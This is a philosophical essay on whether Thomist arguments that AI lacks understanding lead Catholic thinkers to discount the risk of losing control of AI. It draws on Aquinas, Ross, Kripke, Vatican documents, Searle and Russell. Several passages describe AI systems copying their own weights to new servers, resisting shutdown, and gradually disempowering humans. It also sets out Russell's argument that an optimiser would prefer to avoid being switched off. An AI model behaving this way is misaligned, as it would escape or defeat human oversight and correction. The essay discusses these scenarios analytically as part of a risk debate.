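# Whether Thomist Denials of AI Understanding Lead Catholic Thinkers to Discount Loss-of-Control Risk

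## The question and the terms it uses

Many Catholic philosophers and theologians hold that artificial intelligence (AI) systems do not understand anything. They draw on Thomism, the philosophy and theology that follow Thomas Aquinas (1225–1274). Thomists hold that we understand through the intellect, an immaterial power that grasps what things are in universal concepts. On this view, a machine has no intellect, so a chatbot does not understand the sentences it produces. Some AI researchers fear that AI systems will one day escape human control. Someone who denies that AI understands could easily neglect this risk, reasoning that a machine that understands nothing may also be unable to want anything, so all serious danger must come from the people who design, own or use it (the misuse-only view).

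Pope Leo XIV does not fit this pattern. In May 2026 he published his first encyclical (a formal papal letter), *Magnifica Humanitas*, in which he wrote that AI systems "do not understand what they produce". The Vatican's bulletin *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) says he signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on labour and capital. In September, when a reporter asked him about catastrophic risks from AI, he answered that experts' concerns "should be taken seriously", as The New Indian Express reported in *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'*. So the most prominent Catholic to deny that AI understands does not dismiss the danger. He may be inconsistent, the denial may not lead people to discount the risk, or it may do so for many Catholics but not for him. His example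 refutes the claim that everyone who denies AI understanding ignores the danger, but it does not rule out a tendency to do so.

### Three questions in one

A reader can find out whether Catholic thinkers discount loss-of-control risk by checking whether and how popes, Vatican offices and theologians discuss it in their published work.

The texts are less helpful for deciding whether denying that AI understands *causes* Catholic thinkers to discount loss-of-control risk, because writers seldom explain why they left something out. Comparing cases is more useful. Some Catholics deny that AI understands but still worry about losing control of it, and some people neglect the risk without holding any view about intellects. The more cases of both kinds turn up, the weaker the denial looks as a cause.

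Whether the denial gives anyone a *good reason* to discount the danger is a question of logic. Counting texts can't settle it, because the number of people an argument persuades doesn't show whether it is valid.

Catholic thinkers might discount loss-of-control risk for reasons other than a Thomist denial of AI understanding. If Vatican texts contain little about loss of control, the reason might be institutional, since the Church has long traditions of teaching on work and war and may turn to those subjects first. The reason might also be theological but unrelated to the nature of AI. In *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, the philosopher Stefan Riedener (2021) considers three thoughts that might lead a Christian to set human extinction aside: God will not let it happen, nobody would intend it, and it is not imminent. Riedener rejects all three. None of them depends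 on what AI systems understand, so a Catholic could discount the danger on any of these grounds without considering whether AI has an intellect.

### Misuse, accident and loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026 with guidance from over 100 experts, surveys the evidence on general-purpose AI. It divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and classes loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability. The Catholic debate needs separate terms for loss of control and unreliability.

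Misuse is harm that people cause by using a working AI system for bad ends. For example, a criminal gang might have a model write malicious code and use it to break into a company. The system does what its user wants, and the fault lies with the user.

An accident is harm that nobody wanted, caused by a system that fails or behaves in a way its makers did not foresee, while people can still stop the system. For example, a patient asks a chatbot about a drug, gets a fabricated answer and takes the wrong dose, but the company can still withdraw the chatbot.

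The report defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control" and getting control back is either extremely costly or impossible. An example would be an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) that has copied itself to servers in a dozen countries and keeps running despite its makers' repeated attempts to shut it down. The report describes a laboratory study in which a model copied what the experimenters had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers. But outside the laboratory, models of that period could not reliably get past obstacles such as cloud companies' identity checks.

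According to the report, a loss of control requires three conditions at once. A system must have capabilities that could undermine human control, it must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must have deployed it with enough access to do harm. Experts disagree widely about the odds. Some think that AI will never develop the capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time, while others find even human extinction plausible. The report concluded that current systems could not yet cause a loss of control, but it drew on evidence published before December 2025, which is old for this field. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from August 2026, is somewhat less reassuring. It says that today's systems do use limited control-undermining capabilities in certain scenarios, though it treats this as evidence about component skills,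 not as proof that any current system could cause a full loss of control.

For Thomists the most useful passage in the safety report is a small note under its list of relevant capabilities. The list includes "deception" and "theory of mind", words that seem to credit a machine with a mind of its own. The note explains that the definitions concern only observable outputs and their effects, and assume nothing about whether AI systems are conscious. Deception, for instance, is behaviour that "systematically produces false beliefs in others". Consciousness is not what Aquinas meant by intellect, so the note does not quite speak to his followers. But a definition built from outputs and effects leaves the intellect out too. A Thomist can accept the definition of loss of control, word for word, without conceding that any machine understands anything. (Whether a thing without an intellect could ever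 meet the definition is a separate dispute.)

Misuse and loss of control also overlap. The report allows that someone might design or instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that people should have less control over AI. The Singapore text adds the case of people who deliberately release highly autonomous systems. In both cases a person starts the trouble, but afterwards no one can stop it. A writer who traces every danger to a human culprit may be right about how such a case began and still miss the loss of control that distinguishes it from an ordinary crime.

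### Sudden loss and gradual handing over

"Loss of control" tends to suggest a takeover, in which capable AI systems disable the safeguards and people find out too late. The safety report concentrates on this active kind. Its footnote distinguishes a passive kind, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control. The Singapore definition covers both.

The slow version of loss of control is usually called gradual disempowerment, after Jan Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). The paper argues that as AI replaces human labour and thinking in one domain after another, it weakens both people's deliberate control over institutions and the rough fit between institutions and human interests, which exists because institutions need people to take part in them. It argues that this process could end in an existential catastrophe even without hostile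 AI or a single breakthrough. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI alongside the slow loss of human power.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) departs from the takeover picture in another way, by holding that enough disruption can make people lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, if faulty trading agents wrecked a country's payment system beyond repair, no human or machine would be in charge afterwards.

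Worrying that people will hand their decisions over to AI doesn't require a view on whether AI understands. A Catholic document that warns at length about dependence on machines may therefore express serious concern about gradual loss of control without mentioning the sudden kind. A reader who looks only for takeovers would miss this concern and wrongly conclude that the document doesn't address loss of control at all.

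### Existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as an engineered pandemic that might kill everyone. The term describes how much is at stake, whereas loss of control describes a state of affairs. AI systems could escape control and do ruinous but limited damage, and a nuclear war could end humanity with no AI involved.

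The concept comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in *Existential Risks* counted a risk as existential if the bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A world war with conventional weapons would not qualify, nor would a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from either. In his later wording, which Riedener quotes, Bostrom refers to *premature* extinction. Hilary Greaves explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the adjective is needed because humanity will die out at some point anyway, if only from the heat death of the universe, so extinction as such cannot be the catastrophe.

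Bostrom's phrase refers to intelligent life rather than human life, and this means that the Thomist denial of AI understanding makes the worst outcome worse in one respect. If machines replaced humanity and flourished, someone who thinks machines are intelligent could say that intelligent life had survived. For a Thomist who holds that AI has no intellect, the loss would be total, because nobody left on Earth would understand anything.

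### Aquinas and his standing in the Church

Aquinas was a Dominican friar from southern Italy who taught in Paris, Rome and Naples. In his best-known work, the *Summa Theologiae*, he draws heavily on Aristotle and sets out Christian theology as a series of questions, each with objections and replies. Riedener calls Aquinas's thought one of the most philosophically elaborate and historically influential developments of Christianity.

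Thomism has formal standing in the Catholic Church. In 1567 Pius V named Aquinas a Doctor of the Church, a title for saints whose teaching the Church especially commends. In 1879 Leo XIII called for a revival of Aquinas's philosophy in the encyclical *Aeterni Patris*. Canon law still directs future priests to study theology with Aquinas in particular as their teacher. A Catholic who writes about minds and machines has therefore very likely met his account of the intellect in training, and can appeal to it without defending the choice.

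Catholics do not have to be Thomists. John Paul II wrote in *Fides et Ratio* (1998) that the Church has no philosophy of its own and does not canonise any one philosophy. *Magnifica Humanitas* is not purely Thomist either. María José Atienza (2026), in *What does Magnifica Humanitas say to Catholics today?*, finds that it draws on Aquinas, Augustine, the theologian Romano Guardini and *The Lord of the Rings*. A Catholic can have non-Thomist reasons for denying that AI understands, which makes it harder to blame Aquinas if Catholics neglect loss-of-control risk.

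### Which texts carry weight

Catholics owe different degrees of deference to different documents of the magisterium, the teaching authority of the pope and bishops. The Second Vatican Council gave three signs of how firmly a pope intends a teaching: the kind of document he chooses, how often he repeats the point, and how he words it. Judged by these signs, the texts in the AI debate rank roughly in this order.

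| Kind of text | Who issues it | Weight for Catholics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encyclical | The pope, to the whole Church and often to everyone | The highest of these; calls for assent even where it defines no dogma |
| Doctrinal note | A Vatican department, with the pope's approval | Official teaching, below the pope's own major documents |
| Papal speech | The pope, to a particular audience | Papal teaching, but light unless he repeats it |
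| International Theological Commission document | A panel of theologians that advises the Vatican's doctrinal office | Expert advice, not in itself an act of the magisterium |
| Press remark | The pope, unscripted | Good evidence of what he thinks, with little doctrinal force |
| Private theologian | One scholar | As much as the arguments deserve |

The order in the middle of the table is debatable, because a commission document may take years of work and explain its reasons, and so can reveal more about Catholic thinking than a ten-minute speech of higher rank. Press remarks are the easiest to misread. Courtney Mares (2026) reported Leo's September comments under the headline *Pope Leo XIV says he’s not losing sleep over AI apocalypse fears*, while Channel NewsAsia's headline for the same comments was *Pope says concerns about AI 'should be taken seriously'*.

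A source's rank matters for establishing what the Church teaches, but much less for judging the logic, where a good argument from a private theologian counts for more than an unsupported assertion in an encyclical. The magisterium's authority covers faith and morals, not the probability that an AI system will escape human control, so a pope estimating that probability depends on experts as anyone else would.

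### What counts as discounting

A writer can discount loss-of-control risk by not mentioning it, by explicitly dismissing it, or by giving it low priority relative to the stakes the writer accepts.

Failing to mention loss-of-control risk counts as evidence of discounting it only when a text's subject calls for discussing it, as a general survey of the dangers of AI does and a letter about AI in hospitals does not. Such an omission is weaker evidence in a text from 2020 than in one from 2026.

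Dismissal is easier to spot, because the writer calls the danger impossible, science fiction, or a distraction from real problems. But a Catholic who doubts for technical reasons that AI will ever have the necessary capabilities holds the same view as some of the experts in the safety report. That doubt counts as a dismissal, but it isn't evidence that Thomism produced it.

Low priority is the hardest form of discounting to judge, and it has to be judged by the writer's own standard. Riedener shows how much a utilitarian standard would demand. If humanity could last another billion years with ten billion people alive at any time, each for a century, there are 100 million billion good lives to come. Raising the chance of that future by a millionth of a percentage point is then equivalent to saving about a billion lives, and almost nothing else could matter as much. A Catholic who rejects this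 arithmetic is not thereby discounting the risk. But a writer who grants that AI could end humanity, and then gives that danger two sentences in a long document about jobs and loneliness, should explain why it gets so little attention. The same applies to Pope Leo, whom Angelus News quotes in *Pope Leo urges action on AI dangers but not in 'panic mode'* on the need to keep AI from a point where it "could destroy humanity". Page counts are a crude test of priority, since one sentence that demands binding limits on AI developers may matter more than ten pages of concern.

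## What Thomists deny when they deny that AI understands

When Thomists say that AI does not understand, they mean that it lacks concepts, so it never grasps what something is and never judges anything to be true or false. Accurate output doesn't settle the matter, since a pocket calculator almost never gets a sum wrong, and on their view it still understands no arithmetic. Consciousness is not the main issue either. The philosopher Edward Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, points out that dogs feel pain and want food, and that followers of Aristotle and Aquinas count both as bodily. Dogs still lack concepts.

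### From one horse to a judgement about horses

In Questions 79, 84 and 85 of the first part of the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas explains how people come to understand things. Suppose someone sees a horse in a field.

In Aquinas's account, understanding starts with the senses. He argues in Question 85, *The mode and order of understanding*, that through the senses we can know only individual things, such as a particular brown horse, because each sense works through a bodily organ. The imagination then keeps an image of the horse, which he calls a phantasm. The image is still of one horse, with a particular size and colour.

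The intellect, which has an active and a passive side, then works on the image. The active intellect draws out what makes the animal a horse and leaves aside whatever belongs only to this one. The passive intellect receives the result. Aquinas explains in Question 84 that the image can't act on the passive intellect unaided, because nothing bodily can make an impression on something that has no body, so a higher power has to make the image intelligible.

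He calls this step abstraction. On his account, our concept of a human being leaves out "this flesh and these bones" but keeps flesh and bones in general, since nobody could be human without them. Abstraction doesn't falsify anything. We can think about an apple's colour without thinking about the apple, and we are mistaken only if we conclude that the colour exists by itself.

The intellect uses what it gains in this way to think about horses themselves. Aquinas argues that if we knew only our own impressions, every science would study the contents of the mind, and every opinion would be true. A man whose sick tongue makes honey taste bitter would be right to call honey bitter, because he would only be reporting his impression.

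After grasping what a horse is, the intellect makes judgements by joining one concept to another or separating them, as in "this horse is white" or "no horse is a bird". It reasons by moving from one judgement to another. Aquinas locates error mainly in judgement, where the intellect can join things that don't belong together. On this account, when a chatbot prints a false sentence about horses, a reader who believes it judges falsely, but the chatbot makes no judgement at all.

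Feser uses an example from Descartes to argue that a concept is more than a blurry mental picture. Nobody can form distinct mental pictures of a figure with 1,000 sides and a figure with 1,002, because both look like circles, but anyone can understand the difference clearly.

Aquinas did not think people could do any of this without a body. He held that we need the imagination even to use knowledge we already have, and he noticed that an injury to the organ of imagination can stop a person thinking. In the blog post *In a combox*, Feser (2017) accordingly compares death to a "full body amputation", after which the intellect survives but can do little on its own. Thomists can therefore accept that brain scans show neural activity whenever someone thinks. They hold that the brain is normally necessary for human thought but can't be sufficient.

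### Aquinas's case that the intellect is immaterial

A materialist could accept much of the description so far and say that the brain does the abstracting. Aquinas gives two arguments against this view in Question 75, *Of Man Who is Composed of a Spiritual and a Corporeal Substance*.

One argument starts from the premise that the intellect can know the nature of bodies of every kind. If it had a bodily nature of its own, or worked through an organ, that nature would get in the way, just as a bitter coating on a sick man's tongue makes everything taste bitter. This argument is not very persuasive today, because a camera is a body and can photograph bodies of every kind, including other cameras.

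In a footnote to *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, the philosopher James Ross (1992) offers a better version of the argument. A brain can be in only finitely many states. If each state were a different thought, there might be 10¹⁴⁰ possible thoughts, which would leave infinitely many theorems we could never understand. Ross thinks no theorem is beyond us in principle, once we ignore "accidents" such as limited intelligence. But that is a lot to ignore, and a materialist will reply that we should expect such limits from a finite brain.

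Aquinas's other argument starts from our knowledge of universals. Whatever receives a form receives it according to its own nature. A circle pressed into wax becomes one circle, of a certain size, in a certain place. If the intellect were material, it would receive forms as wax does and would know only individuals, as the senses do. But we can know what a stone is as such, and not just this stone, so the intellect can't be material.

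The philosopher Robert Pasnau calls reasoning of this sort the "content fallacy". A thought about a red car isn't red, so a thought about something universal and immaterial need not be immaterial. Feser replies that Aquinas ascribes universality to the thought as well as to its object. On this reading, a geometer's thought about circles applies to every circle, which nothing material could do. This makes the argument valid, but it is sound only if no material thing can apply to every circle. The printed word "circle" is ink, yet it seems to apply to every circle. Feser answers that the word does so only because people have given it that meaning, whereas a concept means what it does by its own nature.

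### Ross's argument and the quus function

Ross keeps the shape of the old argument but replaces universality with determinacy, which he thinks contemporary philosophers will find harder to deny. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. All formal thinking is determinate.
2. No physical process is determinate.
3. So no formal thinking is a physical process.

Formal thinking includes adding, squaring and drawing inferences such as "If p, then q; p; therefore q". Such thinking is determinate if it is definitely a case of one function and of no function incompatible with it.

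Ross defends the first premise by appealing to what valid reasoning requires. A valid inference can't lead from true premises to a false conclusion in any case, including cases nobody will ever consider. If it were unsettled whether someone was following a valid pattern or a similar invalid one, the reasoning would not be valid. So the whole pattern has to be present each time. Slips don't count against this, since a schoolboy who adds 48 and 37 and gets 75 is still adding rather than guessing.

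Ross supports the second premise with a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke published in 1982. Kripke invented a function called quus. If x and y are both smaller than 57, x quus y equals x + y. Otherwise it equals 5.

| Numbers entered | Plus | Quus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 and 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

Plus and quus give the same result for all 3,249 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56. If a calculator has only ever handled those numbers, its record fits both functions equally well, even if it has worked through every pair.

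If we enter 68 and 57 and the calculator shows 125, it isn't computing quus. But it may be computing a similar function that starts to differ from addition at a million, or at some number too long for the machine to handle. One of Ross's own examples gives ordinary sums for the first 10⁴⁰ years and adds an extra 1 after that, and the calculator won't last long enough to show the difference.

If the calculator shows 5, it might be a broken adding machine or a quus machine that is working correctly. As Feser explains, following Kripke, whether an output counts as a malfunction depends on what the designer meant the machine to compute, and inspecting the circuits won't reveal that.

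Kripke's imaginary sceptic concludes that there is no fact about which function anyone has in mind. Ross concludes instead that a calculator computes neither addition nor the rival function that fits its outputs equally well. "The machine adds the way puppets walk," he writes. He argues that adding requires doing something that is definitely addition, and nothing the calculator does is definitely addition.

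Ross also allows that calculators get our results "perhaps even more reliably than we do". He compares them to a flight simulator, which really trains pilots although nobody in it leaves the ground. His denial is about the kind of process inside the machine, and he does not predict that its answers will be worse than ours.

Chatbots mostly produce sentences, so denying that they understand requires more than an argument about arithmetic. Ross extends his conclusion to asserting, hoping and intending. He reasons that anyone who asserts something does what another person could have done in other circumstances, so every thought has a general form. But he admits that this wider claim is harder to prove. The case against machine understanding is therefore strongest for arithmetic and logic and somewhat weaker for ordinary conversation.

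### Feser's defence

A materialist can reject the first premise and say that people only simulate addition too. Ross thought the cost of this would be "astronomical", and Feser explains why. He finds it wildly implausible that nobody has ever added two numbers. Mathematics, logic and the sciences that rest on them would become very hard to explain. No argument would ever be strictly valid, including the materialist's own. Worst of all, to deny that we ever add, we must have a definite idea of what adding would be, and that idea is itself a determinate thought.

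Others dispute the second premise. Peter Dillard objects that computer circuits contain and-gates and or-gates, which differ in a definite way. Feser answers, as he did about the calculator, that we can't tell from the physics alone whether a circuit is a working and-gate or a faulty gate of another kind. Brian Leftow suggests that the brain's surroundings might settle what the brain alone does not. Feser replies by treating the brain and its surroundings as one large machine and asking the same question about it.

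Paul Churchland's materialism is the closest of these positions to modern AI. He describes a conceptual framework as a "high-dimensional activation space" in the brain, and an engineer might describe the inside of a language model in similar words. Churchland thinks these patterns of activation can represent the world well or badly but can't be true or false. Feser asks why we should call them understanding if they can't be true or stand in logical relations. Churchland might not mind giving up the word "understanding", provided that his patterns explain what people and machines can do.

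The hardest objection comes from Kripke himself. If his puzzle shows that calculators don't add, it seems to show that people don't either. Nothing in my past behaviour, feelings or mental images proves that I meant plus and not quus. Even if I said to myself "I mean plus", I could still ask what I meant by "plus". Calling the mind immaterial doesn't obviously help, since Kripke asks how any finite state of a finite mind could rule out a quus-like reading.

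In reply, Feser borrows a scholastic distinction between two kinds of sign. We can describe smoke, a barber's pole or a written word without mentioning what it signifies, so each can be separated from its meaning. A concept, on Feser's account, is nothing over and above its meaning, so the sceptic cannot separate the two. Feser argues that there must be signs of this second kind, because if every sign got its meaning from another sign, the explanation would never end. He concedes that such states may remain mysterious, but he thinks this is better than accepting a contradiction.

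This is a good reason to believe that some thoughts have definite content, but a weaker reason to believe that only something immaterial could have it. If we can accept definite meaning as a basic fact about minds, a materialist will ask why it can't be a basic fact about certain brains. Feser would say that a brain state always has a physical description that leaves its meaning open. The materialist would reply that the thought and the brain state are the same thing described in two ways, and that a description can leave out something real. Neither side has a decisive argument, and Dillard returned to the dispute a year later in *Ross revisited* (2014).

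### Two Vatican explanations

Vatican documents are much less technical than Ross, and they don't all rest the denial on the same ground.

*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note from the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education, draws on Aquinas to distinguish *intellectus*, the immediate grasp of a truth, from *ratio*, the step-by-step reasoning that leads to a judgement. Like Aquinas, it treats the two as ways in which a single intelligence works. Something with no grasp of truth at all therefore doesn't reason either, even if it is sold as a "reasoning" model and produces a convincing chain of steps.

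In the same note, the Vatican calls AI's intelligence functional. Engineers judge a system by whether it gives suitable responses, regardless of how it arrives at them. A machine passes Alan Turing's test, for example, if a person can't tell its behaviour from a human being's. The Vatican concludes that AI has sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, "but not the ability to think".

A Thomist can agree up to this point. But the Vatican also lists other things that AI lacks, such as a body, a childhood, emotional responses, and the wisdom people gain from an illness or a reconciliation. It also describes AI as confined to a "logical-mathematical framework". Ross would have objected to that phrase, because he thought no machine could do logic or mathematics.

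Leo XIV (2026) gives the second kind of reason in paragraph 99 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, where he connects AI's failure to understand what it produces with its lack of an "affective, relational and spiritual perspective". Is that a Thomist reason?

Aquinas thinks that angels, who have no bodies or senses, understand better than we do because they see at once what we have to work out. So on his view a body and bodily feelings can't be requirements for understanding as such. They aren't enough for it either. Aquinas assigns fear, anger and similar passions to a power that works through the body and that we share with animals, and a horse can be frightened without having concepts. If "affective" refers instead to the love that belongs to the will, Aquinas would say that this love depends on understanding rather than the reverse, since for him the will follows the intellect.

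Aquinas thought that people are social by nature, but his account of abstraction and judgement doesn't mention relationships either. By "spiritual", Leo may mean that AI has no immaterial soul, which is the Thomist reason, or that it doesn't pray or seek God, which is not. Leo's ground as a whole is compatible with Thomism and fits its view that human beings are a unity of body and soul, but it is not Aquinas's reason for saying that a thing lacks understanding. It is closer to the personalism of many twentieth-century Catholic writers, who began from the person's inner life and relations with others.

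Changes in AI could undermine one of these grounds without affecting the other. Suppose engineers built a robot with skin, put it in a family for twenty years and let it learn from what happened there. Someone who had denied that AI understands because it lacks a body and a shared life would have to reconsider, or at least find another reason. The Vatican writes that AI "cannot currently" replicate moral discernment, which leaves some room for change. Ross's conclusion would not change, because the robot would still be a physical system.

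If Leo's denial is only partly Thomist, his concern about AI's dangers is also weaker evidence about where Thomism in particular leads.

### What the denial leaves open

Thomists already accept that an animal can succeed without concepts. Feser borrows an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which a dog eats fresh meat, tinned meat, or a vegetable protein that looks, smells and tastes the same. Because the dog has no concept of meat, it makes no sense to ask whether it holds a true belief about what it is eating, but it still finds the food.

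Ross's argument applies equally to a pocket calculator and to the most powerful computer anyone could build. Both lack understanding, so their lack of it can't tell us which of them is more capable. A Thomist may say that words such as "planning" apply to machines only by analogy, and still accept that AI systems can do all of the following, so long as the words describe results:

- Prediction, such as forecasting the path of a storm or the next word of a sentence from patterns in past data. The Vatican lists storm forecasts among the ordinary uses of AI.
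- Search, such as going through millions of chess positions or possible drugs and keeping the ones with the best scores. The program needs a way to compute the score, and it can do without a concept of chess or of medicine.
- Planning, in the sense of producing a series of steps that would bring about a certain result if someone or something carried them out. Thomists reserve the full sense of the word for a being that grasps the goal as a goal, but a route to the airport works equally well whether a person or a program drew it up.
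- Persuasion, in the sense of producing words that change what people believe or do. The readers supply the understanding. The Vatican accepts that AI can write text that nobody can tell apart from a human being's.
- Writing code. A program runs in the same way whoever or whatever wrote it. Ross discusses a four-line program that prints the cube of one number after another without end. He denies that a machine running it is definitely computing cubes, but the cubes appear on the screen all the same.
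- Outperforming people at each of these. Ross grants that calculators may be more reliable than we are, and the Vatican grants that AI creates new works with a speed and skill that "often rivals or surpasses" ours. Neither gives a reason to expect that machines will stop at the human level in prediction, search, planning, persuasion or code.

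## The argument from no understanding to no danger

If an AI system can plan, persuade and write code without understanding any of it, then denying that it understands gives no obvious reason to feel safe. Some people feel safer anyway. They may think that a machine that understands nothing wants nothing, so it won't act against us, or that a machine that only imitates intelligence will never be capable enough to defeat us. Thomists and atheists alike could make either argument.

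### The motive version

The full argument from motives has four premises and a conclusion. "Users" here includes the people who design and own a system.

1. AI has no intellect.
2. What has no intellect has no will.
3. What has no will has no ends of its own.
4. What has no ends of its own cannot work against its users.
5. So all danger from AI comes from its users.

John Searle, who was not a Thomist, gave the clearest statement of this argument in "What Your Computer Can't Know", published in The New York Review of Books in October 2014. He was reviewing two books, one of them *Superintelligence*, in which Bostrom argued that a superintelligence, a system that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might destroy us. Searle answered that computers have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", a line quoted in Hibbard's *Comment on John Searle's "What Your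 Computer Can't Know"* (2014). He argued that machines without beliefs or desires can't set out to kill anyone.

He also considered the obvious reply that only behaviour matters. He agreed that a computer's consciousness is irrelevant to whether it can fly planes or win at chess. But he took Bostrom to be worried about a *maliciously motivated* machine, and he argued that the malice would then have to be real, which requires consciousness.

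Levine's *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords* takes the argument to its conclusion. In his summary, computers are no more likely to rise up than tables and chairs because they "won't want anything", so we should attend to the evil results of human behaviour, such as terrorism. He allows that people can misuse computers, as they can misuse fire, but the comparison is awkward because fire also spreads when nobody has misused it. A contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) similarly argued that a tool becomes a threat only if it rebels, and that rebelling would require something like free will.

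Searle's reason for the first premise differs from a Thomist's. He thought that the brain produces consciousness, and that an artificial machine could do so too if it duplicated the brain's causal powers. His grounds for reassurance could therefore disappear if someone built such a machine, while a Thomist's would remain. Michael Augros, who teaches at Thomas Aquinas College, writes in National Catholic Register's *AI Has No Soul* that no AI system "now or ever" can truly think, understand or choose.

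### Competence at the wrong objective

In his review, Searle says he can easily imagine a conscious programmer making robots that kill every human they recognise. This concession damages his case, because he accepts that a machine without a mind could kill on a large scale and rules out only that it would decide to. That leaves open a case he doesn't discuss, in which people program a machine to do something harmless and it does great damage in the process.

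Bostrom worried that advanced AI could be dangerous whether or not it understands anything. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies risks from advanced AI, defended him against Searle in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015). MIRI points out that Bostrom defines superintelligence without taking a position on consciousness. In a footnote, Bostrom says he also doesn't assume "true intentionality", meaning thoughts that are really about something, because the question seems irrelevant to his concerns. Searle doesn't mention either passage.

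Stuart Russell, a computer scientist whom MIRI quotes at length, says the danger lies in "the ability to make high-quality decisions". By quality he means how well an action is expected to score on an objective, presumably one supplied by a human designer. If that objective doesn't match what people care about, a machine that is very good at meeting it will produce results that nobody wanted.

Russell puts part of this mathematically. If a system controls n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. For example, a delivery firm's scheduling program might score timetables only by the number of parcels delivered. The timetable also determines how long the drivers sleep, but sleep isn't in the score. Without any hostility toward the drivers, the program will cut an hour of their sleep if that means one more parcel, and it will keep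 cutting until it reaches a limit that somebody wrote in.

Russell also says that a sufficiently capable system will "prefer" to stay in existence and acquire resources, because both help with its task. His point doesn't depend on the word "prefer", which a Thomist will object to. The scheduling program gives a low score to any plan in which someone switches it off at noon. If it can represent being switched off and has an available action that would prevent this, plans that include that action will score higher.

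Searle had argued that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, didn't really play chess because it wasn't conscious of anything. MIRI asks us to imagine being trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that can crush us. We would care how good the machine was at winning, not whether it counted as a chess player. MIRI's real-world example is the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because its software efficiently did something its programmers hadn't intended.

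People can worry about AI without believing that machines will resent humans. *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people with this worry, calling the idea of robot rebellion "silly" because he thinks the emotions behind rebellion come from human tribal politics.

Russell's reply shows that Searle's conclusion doesn't follow, but not that catastrophe is likely. The scheduling program resists being switched off only if it can represent that event and do something about it, and most software can do neither. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom MIRI also quotes, adds that being smart is not the same as wanting something. He is right that ability doesn't bring any particular goal with it, but people build these systems to pursue objectives, so a machine with no wants of its own will still have something to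 optimise. The roboticist Josh Bongard, in an essay that the Future of Life Institute excerpts, expects the danger to depend on how much leeway we give machines in fulfilling the goals we set. That is a question about engineering and deployment, and we can't answer it by analysing the concept of a will.

### Where the motive version breaks

The first two premises are safe for a Thomist, since for Aquinas the will follows the intellect.

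The argument is valid only if "ends of its own" means the same thing in premises 3 and 4, and no single meaning makes both premises true. If it means ends that a thing grasps and chooses, premise 3 is true but premise 4 is false, because the scheduling program chose nothing and still works against the drivers, and against an owner who would never have agreed to the timetable. If it means any result that a thing reliably works towards, premise 4 is more plausible, but premise 3 is false, since the program reliably works towards more parcels without having a will.

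A bull is a simpler counterexample to the claim that danger requires a will. Thomists hold that a bull has no intellect and therefore no will, yet it can gore its owner. A defender might answer that a bull at least has animal appetites, whereas AI has none, and Augros does deny that AI has sensation or emotion. But the defender would then be claiming that danger requires an appetite rather than a will, which needs a new argument.

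Someone could still defend the conclusion by tracing the harm to whoever wrote the bad objective. That may be the right way to assign blame, but this person may not have wanted or foreseen the harm, and may be unable to stop it. Robert Marks, an engineer who rejects the idea that AI has a mind, writes in Mind Matters that AI can have "overlooked consequences" and that any unforeseen action will not come from intelligence or intent within the AI. Someone could accept both claims and still fear the unforeseen actions.

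### The capability version

The argument from ability doesn't mention motives:

1. AI only imitates intelligence.
2. What only imitates intelligence will always achieve less than the real thing.
3. What achieves less than human intelligence cannot overpower people.
4. So AI will never overpower people.

Premise 3 is weaker than it looks. The philosopher Robert Hanna calls machine intelligence a myth, but he points out that nuclear and biological weapons aren't intelligent either and could kill everyone. One might answer that weapons need people to launch them, and that overpowering a resisting opponent takes something more like intelligence. The argument would then depend on premise 2.

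Searle's analogy with digestion seems to support this argument. A computer can simulate digestion, but it doesn't digest anything. Philip Larrey, a philosopher at the Pontifical Lateran University in Rome, repeats the example in *Would Super-Human Machine Intelligence Really Be Super-Human?* (2017). The analogy works for digestion because the product is physical, and nobody can live on simulated nutrients. But the product of chess is a move, and a move produced by a simulation is as legal and as strong as the same move made by a person. Computer code, forecasts and persuasive letters resemble chess moves in this respect. For such products, the difference between simulating a process and duplicating it may matter a great deal in philosophy but make no practical difference to the people the products affect.

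Some tasks might still be out of reach for a machine that understands nothing. Larrey suggested common-sense reasoning as an example and described a test for it called the Winograd Schema Challenge. A computer reads that a trophy would not fit in a suitcase because it was too big, and has to say what was too big. If "small" replaces "big", the right answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. People do this effortlessly, but no computer had passed the test when Larrey wrote. By 2019, the best language models answered about nine in ten of the original questions correctly.

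Larrey can still hold his view, because he had written that a machine might come to simulate common sense without possessing it. But anyone who took the early failures as a sign that machines lack an intellect should be less sure of that inference, because most of the failures went away and, on the Thomist view, machines still lack an intellect.

The premise that machines lack an intellect neither predicts nor rules out the self-copying discussed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* or the capabilities for undermining control in the Singapore Consensus. The premise would be no better supported if the copying had failed.

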